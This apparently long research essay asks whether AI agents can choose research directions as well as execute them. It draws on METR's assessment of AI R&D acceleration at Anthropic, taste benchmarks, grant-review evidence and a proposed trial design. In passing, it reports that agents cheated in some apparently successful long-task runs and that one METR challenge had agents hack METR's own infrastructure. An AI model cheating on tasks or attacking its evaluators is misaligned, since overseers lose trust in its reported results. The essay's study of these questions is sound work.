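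A result of zero does not show that the true rate is zero. If METR's staff had judged 20 designs and found none useful, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, because at that rate 20 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). A pass mark such as "useful" does not record improvement among designs that fall short of it. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also getting better at hard-to-score tasks, which could be true even if none of the designs is good enough to use yet.

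METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found a similar gap earlier in the year in the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify, such as when rebuilding an existing program or looking for security flaws. They were significantly weaker on challenges requiring strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. METR used eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Strategy in such a challenge differs from choosing a research agenda, but someone who saw only the engineering results would have overestimated the agents.

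SnyderBench showed a similar pattern, with newer models improving much more at designing studies than at asking valuable questions. The two abilities probably rise together, but at such different rates that an execution score is a poor guide to judgment.

### Is choosing a problem like choosing an experiment?

Both choices require an estimate of what is likely to work, as Hamming's criterion for important problems implies. The difference is in where the value of success comes from. Ignoring costs, a simple way to compare two research directions is

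expected value = chance of success × value if it succeeds

An agent choosing experiments for a given problem can rank them by how likely each is to advance the same goal. To choose between problems, it also has to estimate what solving each one would be worth.

Suppose one problem has a 10% chance of success and would be worth 100 if solved, and another has a 50% chance and would be worth 10. Their expected values are 10 and 5. An agent that knows both chances exactly but treats all problems as equally valuable picks the second, which has half the expected value of the first. Better experimental taste would not correct this mistake, because the agent already knows the chances.

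In a field where the available problems are about equally important and differ mainly in tractability, an agent with good experimental taste will choose nearly as well as one that also understands the problems' value. An agent with only experimental taste may choose very badly if the problems' importance varies a hundredfold.

Developing more capable AI is one of the fields where steering and execution are closest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic has sometimes called algorithmic improvements "compute multipliers", because they have the same effect as multiplying the computing power used in training. This gives a company a common unit for comparing very different ideas. An agent asked to find large multipliers could compare a new way of filtering data with a new network architecture, much as the Researcher in TasteVal compares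 experiments. Political scientists have no such unit, and neither do the safety researchers in TASTE, who sometimes disagreed over how to weigh importance against tractability and novelty.

Even with a common unit, results from small experiments can be misleading. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, with some improvements appearing only when companies train larger models. A training method that improves large models but makes small ones worse would be an extreme case. An agent that had developed its research taste through experiments on a single processor would discard this method, which would be sensible at that scale but a serious mistake for a company about to train its largest model. The same skill at interpreting experiments could therefore lead to bad choices at a different scale.

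The claim that execution and steering are one skill is roughly right for a narrow range of problems, those that share a measurable goal and show their promise in small tests. That range matters a great deal to forecasts of AI progress. But an agent with high experimental taste might not be able to decide whether the measurable goal was the right one to pursue.

### Can an agent try everything instead?

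If running an experiment costs almost nothing, an agent might not need good judgment about which one to run. Suppose exactly one of twenty research directions will pay off, and a pilot study immediately reveals whether a direction is the right one. An agent with money for twenty pilots is certain to find it, however badly it ranks the directions. With money for only two, an agent that picks at random has a 10% chance of finding it, while an agent with good enough judgment to rank it in the top two half of the time has a 50% chance.

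This changes when the value of a direction becomes clear only late in a project. If a pilot can't show whether a direction is worthwhile but a full project can, and a full project costs as much as ten pilots, the money for twenty pilots buys two full projects.

| Budget | When success becomes visible | Chance of finding the winner, picking at random | Chance with good judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
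| 20 pilots | In the pilot | 100% | 100% |
| 2 pilots | In the pilot | 10% | 50% |
| 20 pilots | Only after a full project | 10% | 50% |

Real pilots usually fall between these extremes. For example, a pilot might give a promising result for the winning direction 80% of the time and for each of the others 10% of the time. Twenty pilots would produce an average of 0.8 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.7 promising results. Following these up with full projects costs as much as another 27 pilots, which brings the total to 47 for an 80% chance of success. That is far less than the 200 needed to carry out every direction in full, but more than half of the spending goes on telling the winner from the false alarms.

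Agents can add to the false alarms by cheating, as METR found in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. People also have to review the results, and Chan and colleagues warn that automated researchers could produce more experiments, code and decisions that need review. When agents run a thousand experiments and a person picks the three results worth pursuing, that person is still steering, but after the experiments instead of before them.

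Cheap labour also does not make experiments free, because they use computing power. Cotra uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

research output ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

If agents make labour ten times as plentiful and the number of processors stays the same, output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. There are then ten times as many possible experiments for the same processors, so the choice of which to run matters more. It is uncertain how soon a shortage of computing power will constrain progress. Davidson argues that Anthropic's recent acceleration rules out the view that such a shortage would prevent extra labour from helping much, but that it could still slow progress later.

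The example also depends on the winning direction being on the list. Tang and Yang found that AI-generated ideas cluster more than human ones, and funding more pilots will not uncover a direction that no agent proposes.

Trying many approaches works well when a score identifies the best one, as in RE-Bench. Many problems in AI development have this form, so there is good reason to expect rapid progress on them even if agents' judgment does not improve. This argument is much weaker for questions where it takes a year to learn whether an answer is useful.

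### What acceleration at AI companies shows

AI companies have more experience with research agents than anyone else, so their records should help show whether agents can choose research directions. METR's study of four developers found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas. This is some evidence that agents were not yet good at it, because these companies have strong incentives to use any ability their models have. But managers might also make these decisions themselves out of habit or because they are accountable for the results. The study covers early 2026, so at the current pace of progress it may be out of date.

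The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement behind this conclusion. Scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

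Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but was more tentative in attributing about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

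Even if Anthropic's progress has exactly doubled and AI caused all of the increase, this would not show who chose the direction of the research. The same increase could come from agents carrying out researchers' ideas more quickly or from agents coming up with better ideas.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Progress in AI comes from training compute and better algorithms. If each contributed half of the earlier progress, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. In the square-root model above, with experimental computing power unchanged, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive (2² to 3²).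 New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final estimate is around ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

A tenfold speed-up sounds like more than faster coding could achieve, and it might seem to imply that agents have taken over some of the thinking. Whether it does depends on how researchers used to spend their time. If c is the share of their time that went on choosing what to do, and AI makes everything else s times as fast, then

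overall speed-up = 1 / (c + (1 − c)/s)

If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time (c = 5%) and stays at its old speed while AI makes the rest of their work 20 times as fast (s = 20), the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/20), or slightly more than ten. If choosing took 20% of their time, the speed-up could not exceed five, so a tenfold speed-up would mean that AI was helping with the choices as well. Cotra describes AI letting researchers think, read and do everything else ten times as fast, which is closer to the second case. The published evidence does not settle the value of c. It would help if companies tracked how their researchers divide their time and how far they use AI in high-stakes decisions, as Chan and colleagues recommend.

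Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" does not distinguish between the two cases either. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI plausibly explains the difference. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. That would be very important, but it could be true while people still set every research agenda.

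A study can measure a speed-up while holding the research direction constant. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody in the study chose what to work on, so a newer model can save people almost half their time without contributing to the choice of problem.

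Google DeepMind's figures look quite different from Anthropic's. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Steering a code change is narrower than choosing a research direction, since it can mean correcting an agent halfway through a repair. The 88% also includes changes for which people wrote some of the code themselves. The other 12% does not show agents setting direction, because a person may have requested the change and left the agent to finish it. The company's view may also be shifting. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor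 in recent gains.

Benchmark scores may not reliably predict even execution inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their staff use agents. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's time horizons, and from differences in how each company defines a task. But if benchmark scores overstate how well agents do real tasks that people chose for them, they are an even less reliable guide to how well agents would choose the tasks themselves.

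### A CRISPR-like enzyme system and who found it

A dispute in biology shows that it can be hard to tell who steered a project, even after it has succeeded. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. The search took almost 20,000 hours of agents' time, which no human team could have matched in a day.

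Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

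These accounts differ on who chose the research direction. If people chose the databases and told the agents to look for systems resembling CRISPR, the agents carried out an enormous search for a target that somebody else had set. If the agents chose that target themselves, or picked the system out from thousands of other oddities without being told what would count as interesting, they set part of the direction. If the idea came from the Copenhagen team's work, people outside the project made the most important choice. Anthropic's statements are evidence against two ways the idea could have come from that team, but they do not show how much Anthropic's own staff guided the agents.

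The match with the Copenhagen work is inconclusive, because two groups that search the same kind of data for the same kind of system may well find the same thing independently. Independent discovery would also suggest that specialists already considered the direction promising, so an agent that chose it would have shown competent judgment but not unusual foresight.

The case also shows that people can recognize a successful search before they know the value of what it found. As of early October, the agents had shown that they could find something new in a huge amount of data, but nobody knew what the enzyme system did, so it was too early to tell whether it had been worth finding. We also can't tell from one announced success how often such searches find nothing. Even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, the finding is strong evidence of agents' ability to search but much weaker evidence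 of their ability to choose what to search for.

### Will judgment catch up?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability, though they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. On this view, even if agents could set a research agenda well, a company would have to learn when to trust them before handing its agenda over. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks were unsurprising and that much more work was needed to understand them.

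Others read the same evidence as a sign that the remaining human role will soon disappear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further, and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson also now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner, because models are better at research and improving faster than Davidson had realised. Full automation would have to include choosing what to study, so these forecasts assume that AI's judgment will improve quickly, or that AI research needs less judgment than people think.

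The assumption is reasonable for the parts of AI development that have a common measure of success and quick experiments. There is less evidence for it in other research because, as Lorica notes, much of what METR could measure at Anthropic involved tasks with clear answers. If that evidence shows no bottleneck, judgment may not be holding progress back, or the measurements may not cover the work in which it would.

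The two sides may also disagree less about the data than they seem to. Suppose that skill at execution and skill at judgment both double every four months, and that judgment is a year behind. If execution is at 8 on some common scale, judgment is at 1, and a year later they are at 64 and 8. One observer can truthfully say that the gap has grown from 7 to 56, and another that judgment has reached the level execution had a year earlier. Their forecasts differ only if the delay is getting longer or shorter, and estimating that requires comparable measurements of judgment at several dates.

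SnyderBench has some of the few measurements of how well models choose research questions. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Snyder's papers on the value of the question. If that lead holds up with better graders, it is evidence that models can improve at choosing questions, but one model's result is not enough to estimate how far behind other models are.

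## How to test whether an agent steers research usefully

An agent may choose a research question, investigate it and find something valuable even if it is bad at choosing questions, because several other things could explain the success. A convincing test has to rule them out.

### Ruling out other explanations

If an agent's instructions name a topic and describe what to look for, its success shows only that it can carry out a task. A test of whether it can choose a research direction therefore needs an open set of questions, including bad ones that the agent could pick. The test also needs a record of everything people told the agent before and during the work. Without that record, readers may credit the agent with a choice that a person made, a possibility Mestre raised about the CRISPR-like enzyme system.

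An agent can also choose its question after seeing the answer. If it runs fifty experiments and writes up the one that worked, it will seem to have picked the right experiment from the start. Recording each choice before the work begins prevents this. A developer can likewise publicise one successful project and never mention the failures, so the test has to count every attempt.

Good execution can make a mediocre research question look like a good one. If the agent investigates its own questions and people investigate theirs, a difference in results may only reflect who writes better code. The same executor should therefore investigate every question without knowing where it came from.

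Even then, a high success rate may only mean that the field is full of good questions. To check this, a test can compare the agent's questions with three other sets. Random draws from a pool of feasible questions show how well an agent would do by choosing at random. Obvious questions, such as the follow-up that most readers of a recent paper would suggest, show whether the agent adds anything to common sense. Experts' questions show whether people would have chosen better.

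Evaluators also have to investigate a sample of the questions that the agent rejected, because the results from the questions it picked don't show whether it chose better than chance. Suppose an agent picks 10 questions out of 100, and 4 of them lead to something valuable. If 36 of the other 90 would have done so too, the success rate is 40% in both groups and the agent's choice added nothing. If only 9 of the 90 would have, the agent's picks succeeded four times as often as the questions it rejected.

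Judges may also mark a question down because an AI chose it, or reward a convincing description of work that will fail, as reviewers did when Si and colleagues showed them unexecuted ideas. They should assess finished results without knowing who chose the question, and again after other researchers have had time to use the results.

### A trial with one executor

The organisers of such a trial could pick a field with fairly cheap experiments, such as training small language models. They would tell an agent and a group of experts what data and computing power are available, and give both the same time to propose questions and choose the ones most worth pursuing. For each chosen question, the agent or expert would write down why the answer would matter and what would count as a valuable result.

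The organisers would then add two more groups of questions. They would draw one at random from the feasible questions that the agent and the experts proposed but did not choose, and this group would also serve as the sample of rejected options. The other would be obvious follow-ups to recent papers, taken from lists like those Kanke had models write. A fresh copy of the agent would investigate every question with the same instructions and budget, and write up the results in the same format.

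Everything after the choice is the same for all four groups, so any difference beyond chance comes from the questions. Comparing the executor's results on the agent's questions with its results on the experts' questions shows what the agent adds when it has, in effect, an open mandate instead of a set task. If 35% of the agent's questions and 20% of the experts' questions lead to valuable results, letting the agent choose raises the success rate by 15 percentage points. If the rates are equal, letting the agent choose saves the experts' time without improving the research. If the agent's rate is lower, people should keep choosing the questions, however good the agent is at carrying them out.

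The result would apply only to this executor. In five evaluation runs, Fujimura's agents chose their questions partly for feasibility, and an agent may be good at picking questions that suit agents. An expert might propose a better question that the executor lacks the skill to investigate. This would not matter to a company that plans to have agents do the work, but it would weaken any claim that the agent has better taste than the experts. Having people investigate some of the questions too would show how much the result depends on the executor. It would be expensive, since the researchers Si and colleagues recruited spent about 100 hours on each idea.

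Steering research includes revising the plan as results arrive, as well as choosing the initial question. Kanke suggests giving an agent a fixed budget to divide among its own proposals, letting it revise the plan after the first results, and giving human researchers the same budget for comparison. The trial could include such revisions by sending the executor's interim reports to whoever chose the question, who would then continue, change or stop the project. Running some projects without these checkpoints would show whether the agent's changes of course improve or worsen the results.

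Many organisations will have people and agents choose research directions together. Chan and colleagues propose comparing AI-only, human-only and mixed teams, with rules set in advance for when people may review the agent's output, redirect the agent or take over part of the work. If mixed teams do best, people still contribute something. Chan and colleagues warn that recruiting skilled participants is expensive, and that results are hard to compare over time because each study involves different people.

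### How many directions the trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two success rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of directions each group needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 35% and 20%,

n = 7.84 × (0.2275 + 0.16) / 0.15² ≈ 135

A trial with four groups therefore needs about 540 directions. Proposing and running them would cost less than $2,000 at the cost of Kanke's 45-minute pilots, or up to $1.6 million with the $3,000 model budget that each agent had in the shadow evaluations. Judging would add about $770,000 if three experts each spent four hours on every project, at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn count for their experts' time. Few university groups could afford this, but an AI company easily could.

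Existing studies are much smaller. In the shadow evaluations, reviewers rejected both papers from the main runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%, because at that rate two attempts would both fail about 5% of the time (0.22²). With seven directions per group, the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the rates are about 80% and 20%.

Running more experiments on the same few papers does not solve the problem. Kanke's 415 experiments came from seven papers, and an agent may do well on all the experiments from one paper because that paper happens to suit it. Kanke therefore calculates confidence intervals across papers. If an effect's standard deviation across papers is s, a 95% interval extends about 0.9s either side of the average with seven papers, and about 9s with two.

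Small studies can still detect large effects. For example, the share of experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the paper was 48 percentage points higher for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol than for the two larger Claude models (interval 29 to 66). Small studies can also show how projects fail, since one detailed log can establish that an agent dropped a promising idea after a weak test. But they cannot show whether an agent chooses slightly better or worse than an expert.

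### How well people choose

The largest body of evidence on how people choose research comes from grant review. Reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) score applications, and the agency mostly funds those with the best scores. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* summarises an analysis of 130,000 funded grants, in which those scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact publications. Reviewers can therefore predict, to some extent, which projects will do well.

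Reviewers have much more trouble ranking the strong applications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the top 20%, where the agency makes most of its difficult decisions. The scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score 54% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

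These figures probably understate reviewers' ability. The grants had already passed a demanding selection, which leaves less variation to predict, and citations are an imperfect measure of value. Nobody knows what the rejected applications would have produced, because few received funding. Still, Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could pick the top 20% of applications and then award funding at random among them, and *Research Funding* argues for a modified lottery on the same evidence. If a lottery is a serious alternative to expert judgment, a trial of agents should also include random choices.

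Reviewers also disagree with one another. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg and colleagues studied four Norwegian funders and estimated the reliability of a single review, meaning the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. If r is the reliability of one review, the average of k independent reviews has a reliability of

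kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

To reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good", the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application, but they averaged between 3 and 5. Specialist reviewers disagreed roughly 15% more than others, possibly because they received more complex applications or noticed more debatable points.

Discussion can make this problem harder to see. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, no better than chance. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. A trial should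 therefore use judges who work separately, or several panels that do not talk to one another.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, however, reports high agreement between reviewers in a European Union funding scheme, even before they discussed the proposals. Agreement also depends on the quality of the applications. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. This is partly because poor scores cover a wide range, so two reviewers can give very different scores and still both reject an application.

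An agent should have to match the measured performance of human reviewers, not an ideal. The NIH's reviewers pick the better of two strong projects only slightly more often than chance, so if an agent does the same, keeping the choice with people would not obviously lead to better research. However, an agent that only matches reviewers at ranking strong proposals has shown very little skill.

A trial with 135 directions per group could easily miss an agent whose advantage over random choice is as large as that of human reviewers. According to Fang and colleagues, if the NIH could fund only half of its top-scoring grants and chose by score, a grant from the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of funding, compared with 50% in a lottery. Detecting that difference takes about 600 directions per group.

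Scientists may be better at choosing their own questions than at reviewing grant applications, because they know what they can carry out and because review panels see only ideas that applicants have already judged worth submitting. The trial should therefore test its own experts under the same conditions as the agent, instead of taking their success rate from grant review.

### Value that takes years to appear

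The value of some research questions becomes clear only after several years, when the agent that chose them will be obsolete. Evaluators can best address this by judging every direction at fixed dates, such as on completion and after one and three years, and measuring how well the early judgments predict the later ones. Future trials could then rely on early judgments with a known error rate. Zhong and colleagues have started something similar with a public leaderboard that will compare agents' current proposals with future papers, though this records only what researchers go on to study, not whether it was worthwhile.

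A trial that judges research directions early needs more of them, because early judgments can be wrong. If they are right 80% of the time, for both successes and failures, true success rates of 35% and 20% would appear as 41% and 32%. The trial would then need about 445 directions per group instead of 135.

### Judges who share the agent's preferences

In rTaste, an agent's ranking agreed more with rankings by models from the same provider than with rankings by other models. The agents put their obvious ideas first, and the models that ranked the proposals and the auditors who saw the results also favoured obvious follow-ups. An agent could score well with such judges because its preferences match theirs.

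The organisers should use human judges from different institutions, and any AI judges should come from providers other than the agent's, because adding more judges of the same kind would not remove a preference they share. Human judging costs far more than automatic grading, and people who work in the same field may still favour whatever is fashionable in it. Evidence that other researchers later used a result is a partial check on the judges' assessments.

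Blinding may also fail. Reviewers in IdeaTaste recognised most of the AI proposals, though they also labelled 39% of the human papers as AI-generated. Having one executor write every paper removes differences in style, but the choice of topic may still reveal the source. The organisers can ask judges to guess whether a person or an agent chose each question, then check whether their ratings correlate with their guesses.

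### Success rates that reward timid questions

An agent can raise its success rate by choosing questions with predictable answers. Suppose safe questions succeed 90% of the time and each success is worth 1, while bold questions succeed 10% of the time and each success is worth 20. Bold questions are worth more on average (2 against 0.9), but a trial that counted successes would rank the safe ones higher after a few projects.

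To fix this, judges can score how valuable each result is, with credit for negative results that settle something important. They then have to decide whether one result is worth two or twenty times as much as another, which is harder than deciding whether a project succeeded. The trial also has to be larger, because most of the value comes from rare successes. In this example, the trial would need about 230 directions per group to show that the bold questions are better.

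### Training against the test

Any widely used measure of taste can become a training target. *TIGER* (2026) describes a system that learns a reward model from a researcher's ratings of candidate ideas, then trains an idea generator to satisfy that researcher. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* does something similar with preferences based on citations. Such training could be useful, but if the same ratings or citations are also used to test the agent, a high score may show only that it has learned what the raters like or what gets cited.

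Training is less of a problem when the test measures what people want. An agent that has learned to choose questions whose results hold up and prove useful for years has learned to choose well. Organisers should therefore rely on actual results where they can, use new questions and different judges in each round, and keep the judges' identities secret until the round ends. The drawbacks are that scores from different rounds are harder to compare and outsiders can check less. Jaffe and Sherburn accepted some of these drawbacks when they kept TasteVal's tasks secret. They note that AI companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental taste, so the problem could grow.

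### Existing studies and the requirements

None of the main studies meets every requirement. In the table, a shared executor carries out every competitor's choices.

| Study | Open questions | Choice recorded first | Shared executor | Compared with | Rejected options carried out | Judgment of value | Every attempt counted | Human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn | No | Yes | Yes | Experts | No | None, only a metric | Yes | Fixed instructions |
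| rTaste, Kanke | Around a given paper | Yes | Yes, two in rotation | Random picks and first ideas | Yes, all | Blind but immediate, by AI | Yes | Fixed instructions |
| TASTE, Baig and colleagues | No | Yes | None | Experts and guessing | No | Before any work | No, clear cases only | Not applicable |
| Execution study, Si and colleagues | Within seven topics | Yes | No, people assigned at random | Experts | No | Blind, on completion | Yes | On record |
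| IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues | Within an area | Partly, as some models may have seen later papers | None | Published papers | No | Later papers and blind review | Yes | Varied on purpose |
| Shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues | No | Partly, in logs | No | No other group | No | On completion, not blind | Yes | On record |
| Five evaluation runs, Fujimura | Within an area | Partly | No | No other group | No | Human evaluation still to come | Yes | On record |
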